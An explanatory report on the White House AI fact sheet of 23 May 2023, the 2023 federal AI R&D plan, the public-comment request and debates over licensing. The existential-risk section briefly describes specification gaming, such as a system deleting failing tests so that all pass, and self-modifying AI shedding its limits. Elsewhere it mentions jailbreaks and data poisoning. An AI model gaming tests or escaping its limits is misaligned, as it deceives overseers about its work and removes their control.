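# The White House fact sheet of 23 May 2023 on responsible AI research, development and deployment

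## What the White House announced on 23 May 2023

On 23 May 2023 the White House, then under President Joe Biden, published a fact sheet on artificial intelligence (AI), *Biden-Harris Administration Takes New Steps to Advance Responsible Artificial Intelligence Research* (2023). It announced three documents: an updated plan for federal spending on AI research, a request for public comment on national AI policy, and an Education Department report on AI in teaching and learning. It also announced a meeting with workers whose employers use automated systems to monitor them.

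A White House fact sheet is a press document that summarises what the administration has done or is about to do. It has no legal force of its own. Any legal force comes from the plans, notices or orders it describes, so a reader has to check each of them.

Two of the three documents came from the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 to advise the President on science. According to OSTP's *About this Document*, the office coordinates science policy across federal agencies. It also helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the President's budget, review federal research spending each year. OSTP can therefore influence what agencies fund, but it does not regulate companies.

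### Why AI was urgent that month

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2023 millions of people had tried AI tools, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2023). Supporters expected the tools to make medical diagnoses, draft legal briefs and debug software, while others worried about privacy, skewed hiring decisions, scams and misinformation. Madhani (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House unveils new efforts to guide federally backed research*, that investors were pouring money into similar products and that governments around the world had begun to consider how AI might take away jobs or deceive people.

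In the week before the fact sheet, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said that Congress "must move quickly" to regulate AI. That week Senator Gary Peters also chaired a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, the second in a planned series. Government Technology (2023) reported that participants debated whether to regulate the technology. Peters wanted government agencies to adopt AI tools while preparing for the harms the tools could do.

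The administration also held a briefing for AI companies that week. Experts from across the national security agencies described cyber threats to AI systems and ways to secure valuable networks. A trained AI model is a set of computer files, so an intruder can steal it by copying them.

### Two fact sheets in one month

The White House had published another AI fact sheet on 4 May, and the two are easy to confuse. In both, the White House promises "responsible" AI and opens with nearly the same argument about risk, but the two fact sheets have no announcements in common.

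On 4 May the White House announced $140 million from the National Science Foundation for seven new AI research institutes, which would bring the total to 25. Seven AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to let the public test their models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in August. OMB promised draft guidance on how federal agencies may buy and use AI. Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI the same day, and Biden dropped by. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed openness about AI systems, ways to test whether the systems are safe, and protection from malicious attack.

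Only the 4 May package came with new money, a modest $140 million. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, compared that sum with estimated federal AI spending of more than $3.2 billion in fiscal year 2022, of which it would be about 4 percent. His comment appears in *New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (Drexel and Fist, 2023), an annotated version of the fact sheet. The DEF CON test did take place, and an analyst quoted in *Summer of AI Action* (2023), a timeline from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recalled people queuing for over an hour and systems crashing under the demand.

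| Date | Item | Responsible body | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | Seven research institutes | National Science Foundation | Federal funding, with no rules for industry |
| 4 May | Public test of AI models | Seven AI developers | A voluntary promise |
| 4 May | Guidance on agencies' own use of AI | OMB | None as a draft; the final version was to set policies for agencies |
| 23 May | Plan for AI research | OSTP | Guides federal spending; Congress still decides the money |
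| 23 May | Request for public comment | OSTP | Puts questions to the public; no duty to act on the answers |
| 23 May | Report on AI in education | Department of Education | Advice without the force of law |
| 23 May | Listening session with workers | White House | A meeting; creates no duties |

The research plan contained nine strategies and was the first update since 2019. White House officials presented it as a commitment to fund research that serves the public good and protects people's rights and safety. Madhani called it a "tweak" to the existing plan, with more emphasis on work with allies. In the request for information (RFI), OSTP asked the public 29 questions to help it prepare a national AI strategy. The Education Department's report covers uses of AI such as support for teachers and dangers such as algorithmic bias, and ends with seven recommendations.

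None of this obliged a company, a school or an employer to do anything. By contrast, Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed five months later, on 30 October 2023, was binding. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contains the operative words "it is hereby ordered as follows", which rest on the President's constitutional and statutory authority over federal agencies. A President can still rescind such an order, and the Trump administration rescinded this one immediately on taking office in January 2025, according to *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers.

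### Must risk management come first?

The fact sheet's central claim is that to seize AI's opportunities "we must first manage its risks". The administration did not follow that order literally. On the same day, it set priorities for more AI research and described promising uses in classrooms, and it proposed no pause in either. Its readout of the meeting with the chief executives puts the claim more loosely, describing risk reduction as a condition for realising the benefits. In July, Harris went further and rejected the "false choice" between innovation and protection, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* (2023) with consumer, labour and civil rights leaders.

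The administration did put safety strictly first in one case, stating on 4 May that companies have a responsibility to make sure their products are safe before releasing them. Fist gave two reasons for this: harm becomes much harder to prevent after a release, and research on making AI safe lagged far behind research on making it more capable. He pointed to the many successful "jailbreaks" of ChatGPT, in which people used prompts to get around the chatbot's restrictions. But the White House cited no law that required companies to test first. The four chief executives agreed that more work on safeguards was needed and committed to further talks.

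The claim has opponents. Drexel noted that some people in the debate feared misguided regulation could quash innovation, and Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Their worry has some substance, because testing before release takes time and money, and a rule that suits one product may hinder another. Harris's phrase does not address this worry. Protection and innovation can support each other, since customers may avoid a tool they distrust, but the two can still conflict in particular cases. The claim is reasonable if it means that unmanaged risks can spoil the benefits, but it does not help decide how much safety is enough or who should pay for it.

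### The Blueprint and the Risk Management Framework

For the content of "responsible" AI, all three documents lean on two earlier texts. OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, after public consultations that began in November 2021. It contains five protections:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate, that is, treat some groups systematically worse.
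- People should have control over data about themselves.
- People should know when a system is in use and why it reached a result that affects them.
- People should have an alternative, such as a human who can consider their case.

According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Blueprint for AI Bill of Rights*, the Blueprint covers automated systems that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services. These include systems used in hiring, housing, credit, schools and health care. In the launch post, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), White House officials suggested that parents use the Blueprint as a list of questions for school administrators and that workers use it to argue for better conditions. Legislators could write its measures into law.

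The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights does not yet provide the rights its title suggests. Under its disclaimer, which the National Law Review quotes, the Blueprint is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. If an algorithm wrongly turned someone down for a loan, that person would have to rely on existing law.

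Congress called for the AI Risk Management Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published it in January 2023. NIST spent 18 months on it and worked with more than 240 organisations, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is also voluntary. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting responsibilities and procedures across an organisation. The other three apply to a particular system. A hospital that wants software to rank patients by urgency would "map" who could be harmed, "measure" how often the software errs and for whom, and "manage" the risk by correcting the software, limiting its use or dropping it.

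Drexel noted that critics had already faulted both texts for "lacking teeth", but he thought the DEF CON test might at least show how voluntary guidelines work in practice. The framework has outlasted the administration that published it, but in July 2025 the Trump White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST was still working on the revised version in August 2026.

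### The workers' session and what came of it

The meeting with workers grew out of a separate request for information. In *Hearing from the American People*, Mulligan and Yang (2023) announced on 1 May 2023 that OSTP would ask the public how employers use automated tools to watch and manage staff. Their examples included tracking nurses' locations by badge, delivery drivers' speed and acceleration, and every keystroke on office workers' computers. They argued that such tracking can push people to work dangerously fast, deter them from organising a union and contribute to unfair decisions about pay or discipline.

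OSTP published the notice in the Federal Register (2023) two days later. OSTP asked workers whether they knew what data their employers collected and whether employers had used the data to punish them. It asked employers why they had bought such systems, and vendors how they checked that the products worked. OSTP warned in the notice that it would not treat a response as a "binding commitment" to pursue any idea in it. It later moved the deadline from 15 to 29 June in *Automated Worker Surveillance and Management* (2023).

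Accounts differ on the date of the listening session. The fact sheet gives 23 May, as does Bloomberg Law's *White House Examines Worker Surveillance, AI Ahead of Rules Push* (2023), published that day. Two later accounts give 25 May. One is *AT&T Mobility worker discusses impact of AI with White House staff*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA) union, and the other is Anderson's *White House Engages on Employee Monitoring Technologies* (2023), written for an advertising trade association. Both name the same agencies and industries in almost the same words, so they may draw on a shared White House summary, and 25 May may be its date.

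Ylonda Sherrod, a sales and service representative with 17 years at AT&T, told officials that AI tools meant to help with customers' problems typically did the opposite and made the work more stressful. She also objected that workers were "basically training our replacements". Truck drivers, warehouse staff, home health workers and ride-share drivers spoke about safety, privacy and pay. Officials from three White House offices listened, along with staff from the agencies responsible for consumer finance, employment discrimination and union rights. On 30 June the White House held another session with union leaders, including representatives of teachers, actors and screenwriters. The White House (2023) reported that they described inaccurate monitoring and worse mental health, but also AI tools that eased repetitive or dangerous tasks.

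In *Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, analysed 217 comments sent to OSTP. The 211 commenters included 91 workers, 12 unions and 10 trade associations. Privacy was the most common concern, raised by 87 commenters, and 63 raised discrimination or bias. Sixteen commenters thought that monitoring increases productivity and nine that it reduces it, for example because staff jiggle a mouse to look busy. Forty-nine wrote that the tools can make work more dangerous and 15 that they can make it safer.

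These figures show what concerned the people who chose to write, not how common each harm is. The research literature gives a different balance. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, a second report in September 2025, reviewed 122 studies and found 13 in which monitoring could lower the risk of injury and four in which it raised the risk. The employer's purpose seems to matter more than the device. Many of the favourable studies concerned sensors for fatigue or hazards, whereas the danger arises mainly when employers use monitoring to speed up work.

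Bloomberg Law reported in May 2023 that Biden was weighing new regulations on workplace technology. The measures for workers that followed were mostly guidance. In the October 2023 order, quoted by Manufacturing Dive, Biden said that employers should not deploy AI in ways that "encourage undue worker surveillance". A year later, the Department of Labor published best practices for employers under that order, including human oversight of monitoring tools and openness with staff about their use.

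Little of this survived the change of administration. According to GAO, the Labor Department removed the best practices from its website in January 2025. In February, the top lawyer at the National Labor Relations Board withdrew a 2022 memorandum on surveillance and union organising, and in May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rescinded its guidance on employers' use of surveillance-based scores. The public comments that OSTP put on its website in 2024 were gone by July 2025. An information-sharing agreement between the labour board and the consumer bureau, which could cover surveillance by employers, was still in effect that month.

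The National Archives keeps the fact sheet of 23 May in its historical copy of the Biden White House website, under a banner with the words "frozen in time" and a warning that some links may not work. The American Presidency Project at the University of California, Santa Barbara, also hosts the text.

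## The 2023 plan for federal AI research

The R&D plan sets priorities for federally funded AI research. Federal officials wrote it for the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, part of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates research across agencies. OSTP manages the council, and its director at the time, Arati Prabhakar, chaired both bodies. The council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists 27 writers, ten from NIST and the rest from agencies including NASA, the Missile Defense Agency and the Department of Agriculture.

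The Obama administration published the first such plan in 2016, with seven strategies. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, according to FedScoop's *White House unveils new goals for AI*. In 2019 the first Trump administration kept all seven strategies and added an eighth on partnerships, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Updates National AI Research and Development Plan* (2019). The 2023 committee kept those eight, reused some of the older text and added a ninth.

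OSTP had asked the public for comments in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. More than 60 researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and others replied. Many endorsed the existing structure, and a majority raised either the ethical, legal and social effects of AI or its safety and security. The committee took this as a sign that these subjects had become more urgent.

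The committee did not follow all the advice. One of the 15 recommendations in CSET's *Recommendations to OSTP* was to be cautious about long-term research that could produce "general purpose" or "human-like" AI. It instead described general-purpose AI as a vision to work towards, while asking for more research on making such AI reliable.

### The nine strategies

1. Invest for the long term in fundamental and responsible AI research.
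2. Find better ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Study the ethical, legal and social effects of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared datasets, computing and test environments.
6. Measure AI systems through standards and benchmarks.
7. Work out what skills and researchers the country needs.
8. Expand partnerships between government, universities and companies.
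9. Take a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration.

A single paragraph under Strategy 1 covers foundation models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers train such a model on large amounts of unlabelled data and then adapt it to fields such as law or health care. The committee wanted research on the models' tendency to produce false information, the biases they pick up from the internet, privacy, resistance to attack and ways to explain their outputs. It also acknowledged that the field had no unified theory of what AI systems can and cannot do, so developers discover many of a model's limits only by trying it out.

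In Strategy 9, the committee argued that the United States has to work with other countries to stay at the centre of AI research, because the number of AI publications doubled between 2010 and 2020 and the work spread across more countries. It asked agencies to develop common test methods and standards with foreign partners, exchange researchers and find secure ways to share data across borders. It cited a joint programme with Australia's national science agency and an arrangement with the European Commission that includes work on forecasting extreme weather.

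The committee was more wary of countries that "might not share democratic values or respect for human rights". It said agencies should assess the risks of research with partners there, and work with allies to keep advanced AI tools away from adversaries. But the strategy names no such country and gives no test for deciding, so an agency considering a joint project on tumour detection with a university in an authoritarian state would have to use its own judgement.

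### How much testing is enough?

Strategy 4 covers safety and security. By safety, the committee meant reducing the chance that a system causes new harm. By security, it meant checking that the system itself has not been compromised. A self-driving car that fails to notice a pedestrian in heavy rain has a safety problem. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that the car misreads it, the car has a security problem, which can also cause harm.

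The committee left future research to determine how much testing is enough before deploying a system that is non-deterministic or not fully explainable, a question it called fundamental. A non-deterministic system can respond differently to the same input, so it may fail a test it has passed before. If testers also cannot explain how the system reaches its results, they have little basis for predicting what it will do in untested cases.

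One federal project shows how hard it is to establish that an AI system is reliable. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, demonstrated an AI system that warns landing aircraft about objects on or near the runway. The system made no errors in eight test flights, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024). That is encouraging, but a system that made an error on three flights in ten would still have about a 6 percent chance of completing eight flights without an error (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). To show with 95 percent confidence that errors occur on fewer than one flight in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 error-free flights under conditions that match real use.

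Formal verification can cover more cases by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every input within the scope of the proof. The committee wanted to extend such proofs to AI and wanted new programming languages and compilers that make AI more robust. It also asked for ways to check large systems with many components, since components that are safe on their own can interact badly.

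However, a proof is only as useful as the specification it relies on. The 2016 *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, from the government's information technology research programme (NITRD), distinguishes verification, which establishes that a system meets its formal specification, from validation, which establishes that it meets the user's needs. An engineer can specify precisely that a vehicle must never exceed a certain speed, but good medical advice is much harder to specify.

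Attackers make testing harder still, because they search for the cases that testers missed. Some "poison" the training data so that a system learns the wrong thing. Others make changes to an image or sound that people cannot perceive but that alter how the system processes it. In model inversion, an attacker uses a finished model to recover private information about its training data. The committee also worried that because developers depend on only a few tools, one compromised tool could affect many systems. It recommended red teaming, in which trusted people act as attackers. But a defender has to stop every attempt, because an attacker needs only one success. *The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019) had acknowledged that technical solutions "remain elusive", and the 2023 committee described no breakthrough since.

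AI systems still have to be checked after release, and the committee covered this under Strategy 6. Auditors would look for technical faults, such as inaccuracy, and social ones, such as bias and loss of privacy. The committee acknowledged "many unresolved research questions" about how to do this well, and doubted that current methods could keep up as AI spread. It wanted faster methods, more trained auditors, and institutions able to act on the findings. It also wanted standards for impact assessments, partly to prevent assessments that hide harm.

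### Existential risk in three sentences

Strategy 4 includes three sentences on long-term risks, beginning with "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence". An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Artificial general intelligence is, roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. The committee mentioned self-modifying AI as one possible route to it. A system that rewrites its own software might become more capable than its designers expected, or lose the limits they built into it.

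The committee listed two other long-term risks. Society may come to depend on AI so deeply that this dependence causes large-scale harm nobody can predict. AI systems may also meet the measured target without doing the intended task, which is called specification gaming. For example, a programming system told to make every test pass might delete the tests that fail. The committee thought all these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

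The 2016 plan was more specific about what to study. Its writers thought that AI might eventually become capable of "recursive self-improvement", and they proposed four lines of research:

- systems that check their own behaviour against their designers' original goals;
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it;
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value;
- values that provably survive when a system modifies itself.

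Officials repeated this passage word for word in 2019. The 2023 committee left it out of Strategy 4, although it did mention a need to measure "goal alignment". It named the danger more bluntly than its predecessors but gave researchers less guidance. It also made "goal misspecification", the root of specification gaming, look like a more distant problem. In 2016 and 2019, officials had listed it among the ordinary challenges of building AI, because human goals are hard to turn into computer instructions.

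White House officials had earlier argued for spending little time on such risks, in a report that accompanied the first plan. They held that fears of superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy", according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The officials thought the best preparation was to tackle present problems of security, privacy and safety, while also investing in research on longer-term capabilities.

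This works where the same research helps with both kinds of risk. Better defences against poisoned data, for instance, would help any AI system. It works less well for confining a highly capable system or preserving its values when it modifies itself, because fixing a biased hiring tool doesn't require solving those problems. The four lines of research partly filled that gap in 2016.

### What the plan's metrics would miss

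The committee left regulation to other documents and cited two voluntary ones as examples, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The plan contains no rules, so it can make AI safer only if agencies fund the right research and developers choose to use the results.

To track progress, the committee proposed to count:

- money for AI research, education and training, with the number of scholarships and similar awards;
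- programmes that involve several agencies;
- federally supported testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems;
- money for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), its active users and their diversity, and the datasets it makes available.

It called these metrics a "strong basis" for measuring progress on the plan's main challenges. The metrics measure how much the government provides and how many people use it, but not whether AI systems have become safer.

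The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared national facility meant to give researchers computing power, data and tools for AI work. The committee noted that many researchers were leaving universities for companies with better resources, and that smaller colleges often could not afford the computing. It also expected wider access to AI models to help with safety, because more outsiders could examine large models for bias and errors.

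Suppose a team at a small college uses NAIRR to test a medical model and discovers that the model misses a disease more often in women. The metrics would include the facility's budget, the team as a user and perhaps a new dataset, but not the discovery or whether the developer corrected the model. A team that used the same computing time to make a chatbot more persuasive would add as much to the metrics.

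The counts still have some use, because research can take years to produce results and very low use of NAIRR would be a clear sign of failure. But heavy use would not prove success, so officials would also have to follow projects after they ended and check how many serious flaws the users had found, how many the developers had fixed, and whether other teams could reproduce the results.

NAIRR was still a pilot in mid-2025. In mid-2024, it had separate parts for open research, sensitive data, teaching and software. In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration promised to build a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability". The National Science Foundation (NSF), which runs the pilot, said it would soon announce the next phase, according to the American Institute of Physics' science policy news service (AIP, 2025).

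Even spending on NAIRR is hard to trace. The 2023 committee expected the government's annual supplement on information technology research to supply data for its metrics. But the main budget tables in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) sort spending by agency and by 12 broad research areas, with no separate line for NAIRR.

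### Spending and results

The supplement does give totals for AI. Its core figures include only projects with AI as their main subject:

| Core AI research, $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 2,237.0 | 2,357.4 | 1,834.0 |
| NSF | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| Defense, without DARPA | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
| DARPA | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| Energy, without its nuclear security agency | 291.6 | 401.1 | 313.3 |
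| National Institutes of Health | 290.3 | 289.2 | 171.9 |
| NIST | 41.6 | 47.1 | 47.8 |

The 2026 request for AI research is 22 percent below the 2025 estimate, though the estimate includes about $105 million in supplemental funds. The administration requested a larger cut, of a third, to federal information technology research as a whole. Congress may have approved different sums.

Adding AI work in fields such as robotics and cybersecurity brings the 2026 request to $2.8 billion. For 2024, the Biden administration requested $3.1 billion for AI research, according to ExecutiveGov's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities*. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a national programme on AI for science. That sum may cover several years, so it is not directly comparable with the annual figures. The main tables do not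 break down AI money by the plan's strategies, so they do not show how much went to safety.

In the progress report of July 2024, officials sorted federal programmes under the nine strategies and marked 11 of 21 agencies and offices as active on safety and security. By then, NIST had founded the US AI Safety Institute and started a consortium of more than 200 members to develop ways of measuring AI safety. NSF had joined two philanthropic organisations, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, to fund research on AI systems that learn. Researchers in that programme who claim that a system is safe must support the claim with rigorous analysis, backed by experiments, mathematical proof or both.

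The NSF programme comes closest to addressing the committee's question about sufficient testing. No entry under Strategy 4 mentions artificial general intelligence or self-modifying systems. The report also has the same weakness as the metrics, because a mark beside an agency's name means only "some level of effort". Some entries include results, such as the eight runway flights, but many describe only what an agency is funding or plans to do.

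### The promised replacement

On 29 April 2025, three months into Trump's second term, the government asked the public how to rewrite the 2023 plan. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information*, the new version was to secure America's position as "the unrivaled world leader in AI" and guide federal research for three to five years. NITRD accepted responses until 29 May and published them online. The 2023 committee also wanted American leadership, but it opened its plan with the need to manage risks.

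In July 2025 the administration promised the new R&D plan in its AI Action Plan. It wanted the new plan to prioritize interpretability (understanding how AI systems reach their outputs), control (keeping them under human direction) and robustness (making them reliable in unfamiliar conditions). Older work on safety also includes all three. The Action Plan's wider goals for science included better datasets, more computing power for researchers and automated laboratories.

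The new plan had probably not appeared by early December 2026. It is not among the releases OSTP listed for May to October 2026, and in the May 2026 supplement officials tied AI spending to the Action Plan instead. It could have come out through another channel, such as NITRD. Agencies had other instructions from September 2025, when the directors of OMB and OSTP told them to put AI and quantum computing at the top of their research priorities for fiscal year 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025).

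The supplement is the best available guide to which parts of the 2023 plan the second Trump administration has kept. Its six priorities for AI research broadly match the 2023 strategies on basic research, human-AI collaboration, security, datasets, standards and partnerships. Education and training have a separate budget area. International collaboration is now part of the priority on partnerships, and it "must advance U.S. security, economic competitiveness, and global influence".

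Research on ethical, legal and social effects no longer has its own heading. The heading "Safety and security" has become "security and resilience", but it still includes work on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. The section on AI does not mention existential risk.

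## The request for public comment and the planned National AI Strategy

The R&D plan covered only federal research. The Biden administration wanted its National AI Strategy to cover other subjects too, including regulation, jobs, civil rights and the government's own use of AI.

OSTP signed the RFI for the strategy on 23 May 2023, and the Federal Register published it on 26 May. Responses were due by 7 July. *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) limited each person or organisation to one response of up to ten pages, not counting the cover page and references. Respondents could choose which of the 29 questions to answer. OSTP welcomed personal stories as well as legal and technical papers, and promised to consider every comment.

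OSTP also planned to draw on responses to five other federal RFIs, on the R&D plan, accountability for AI systems, the NAIRR, workplace surveillance and biometric technologies. OSTP deliberately asked little about research because people had already had a chance to comment on it.

### Twenty-nine questions

| Theme | Number of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rights, safety and national security | 8 | How can AI find security flaws in critical infrastructure? |
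| Equity and civil rights | 5 | Should laws change to deal with AI-generated sexual content made without consent? |
| Democracy and civic participation | 3 | How should the country respond to AI-generated content in elections? |
| Economic growth and jobs | 7 | How will AI affect workers in other countries, including poorer ones? |
| Public services | 5 | How can agencies make sure that the AI they buy protects people's rights? |
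| Anything else | 1 | What else should the strategy take into account? |

Questions 1, 3 and 23 mattered most for regulation. In Question 1, OSTP asked which measures would protect people's rights and safety, and who should develop and implement them. Assigning this responsibility was difficult. In 2023, a bank regulator could already act against a discriminatory lending program, but no federal agency had general authority over a model like the one behind ChatGPT, which people use for many purposes.

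In Question 3, OSTP asked whether voluntary or mandatory oversight would reduce risk, and whether the government could borrow from other industries. It mentioned registration, incentives, certification and licensing, which differ greatly in strength. A regulator learns from registration who is building what, and a certificate is a statement that a product meets some standard. A licensing requirement can stop a product altogether, because the developer may not go ahead without a licence.

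In Question 23, OSTP asked how to ensure "adequate competition in the marketplace for advanced AI systems". This is hard to answer separately from Question 3, because a licensing requirement that keeps an unsafe model off the market may also keep out a small competitor. OSTP did not ask how to weigh safety against competition.

The list does not include privacy, copyright or loss of human control over AI, although the R&D plan announced the same day discusses existential risk. Respondents could still raise these subjects under the question on national security risks or the open question at the end, and several did.

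### Should AI developers need a licence?

OSTP received 491 comments, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Licensing was already in the news. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had suggested on 16 May that a government agency should license AI companies.

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, wanted the riskiest uses of AI to require government approval before deployment. Shahi and Conner (2023), in *Priorities for a National AI Strategy*, a revised version of the think tank's comment, argued that companies were deploying AI faster than the government could regulate it. They wanted the high-risk category to include systems that affect people's livelihoods as well as those that threaten public safety. They also wanted a specialised regulator and for the President to have the legal power to shut off dangerous AI. The government had struggled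 to act against TikTok, which had a foreign owner, and they expected it to struggle more against a dangerous American system.

Other respondents worried mainly about catastrophe. *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit in Oxford, focused on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose models, which might be able to cause severe harm. As developers train larger models, unintended abilities can appear, which might include manipulating people or developing biological weapons. The paper recommended that the government require developers to assess such risks, bring in outside experts and report very large training runs. Companies that sell computing power would have to check who their largest customers were, much as banks do.

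But they were unsure about licences. They thought the other requirements might be sufficient for the next generation of models, and they worried about stifling innovation. They were more cautious about licences than the Center for American Progress, even though they took the possibility of human extinction seriously.

The obvious way for a rule to define "frontier" models is by the amount of computation used in training, which developers know in advance. *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (Fist, Depp and Withers, 2023) warned that a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the dangerous models, because better training methods reduce the computation needed to build them. It recommended adjusting the threshold over time and testing each model individually. It also asked Congress for a regulator that could enforce minimum standards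 before release.

IBM, which develops AI, wanted the government to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In its comment, quoted in TechTarget's *White House receives feedback on national AI priorities*, the company contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that supports decisions on credit or housing. It argued that existing agencies had expertise in fields such as finance and health. Both IBM and Google opposed a single AI "super regulator", according to MeriTalk.

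Not every developer agreed. Outside the RFI, Microsoft (2023) promised in July 2023 to support a licensing regime for "highly capable models". A draft OpenAI memo contained a similar commitment for future generations of models, according to ExecutiveGov. IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, also listed licensing for certain high-risk systems among the policies to consider.

Start-ups had reason to be suspicious when large companies called for licensing. Engine and the Center for American Entrepreneurship (2023), which speak for start-ups, warned that it would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Large companies have staff who deal with regulators, while the average start-up at the earliest funding stage has only about $55,000 a month to spend. The two groups preferred voluntary audits with a "safe harbour", which would give participating companies some legal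 protection.

This is a good argument against requiring approval for many uses, since a small company with a hiring tool might have to wait months before it could sell anything. It is a weaker argument against licensing only the largest training runs. A company with $55,000 a month could not afford such a run anyway, and could build its product on a model someone else had licensed. The threshold would still need regular revision, because smaller companies would begin to cross it as computing gets cheaper.

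The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, wanted to keep oversight largely voluntary. Its *CTEC Response and Feedback to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023) argued that rules may quickly become outdated as technology changes, and that companies can adapt the AI Risk Management Framework to their own circumstances. The Chamber accepted that developers of higher-risk AI might issue a certificate explaining which standards they follow. But this would be a much weaker check than a licence, because the developer would both choose the standard and vouch for its own product.

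The Chamber's answer on competition was also narrow. It suggested closer cooperation with allies, clearer protection for intellectual property, more resources for the patent office and provisional approvals for applications under review. None of these proposals addressed the market power of large American AI companies. The Chamber skipped the questions on threats to democracy and on harms across the economy.

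The Leadership Conference, a coalition of more than 230 civil rights and other organisations, had different priorities. It considered discrimination a present harm and existential threats "speculative". Its evidence included a review of more than two million mortgage applications, which found that approval algorithms were 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants than similar White applicants. The coalition asked the administration to require federal agencies to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights for any automated system they use, buy or fund. It also wanted regulators to have the staff and expertise to enforce existing civil rights law against companies that use AI.

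A licence for frontier models would not help those mortgage applicants, because a lender can score applications with a small program that takes little computing power to train. Approval based on use, which the Center for American Progress proposed, could cover the lender but might miss a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities and no particular use. The government could therefore adopt both kinds of rule. The Center for American Progress sent its own comment and also signed the Leadership Conference's.

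Respondents disagreed more sharply over whether to require anything in advance, and they had little direct evidence on the question. Engine and the Center for American Entrepreneurship relied on European privacy law, which they said penalised smaller companies. That law governs personal data across the whole economy, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if a government licensed a handful of very large models.

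### An executive order, but apparently no strategy

The Biden administration appears not to have published any document under the name National AI Strategy before Biden left office in January 2025. MeriTalk still described the strategy as "upcoming" when it reported on the comments in July 2023, and Shahi and Conner wanted OSTP to publish it by the end of that year.

Biden's executive order of October 2023 took over much of the planned strategy's role. A strategy might have explained how the administration would choose between competing aims, whereas in the order Biden gave agencies a long list of tasks, many with deadlines. Most of the RFI's themes and some of the respondents' requests appeared in the order, but this does not show that the comments were the reason. For example, the Center for American Progress asked for a White House council on AI, and Biden created one. But the Center had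 made the same recommendation before the RFI, and officials may have had the idea independently.

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. The initial threshold for most models was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than developers were known to have used for any model at the time. Biden did not introduce licences or a new regulator, and he would probably have needed a law from Congress to do either properly. His requirements were closer to the reporting rules that Schuett and colleagues wanted than to government approval before release.

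The table compares some of the order's measures with those in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025:

| Subject in the RFI | Order of October 2023 | Action Plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | Reports from developers on the largest training runs and on safety tests | Federal testing of advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with developers |
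| Equity | Guidance for landlords, benefit programmes and federal contractors on preventing discrimination | Removal of diversity and equity from NIST's framework |
| Democracy | Guidance on labelling AI-generated content | Help for courts in dealing with fake evidence |
| Jobs | Studies of AI's effects on work, and advice for employers | Studies of AI's effects on work, and retraining |
| Competition | Encouragement for the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers | Better access to computing for start-ups and academics |
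| Public services | A chief AI officer in each agency, and safeguards for risky uses | AI tools for federal staff whose work could benefit |

Democracy had the fewest questions of the RFI's five main themes, and Biden gave it no section of its own in the order.

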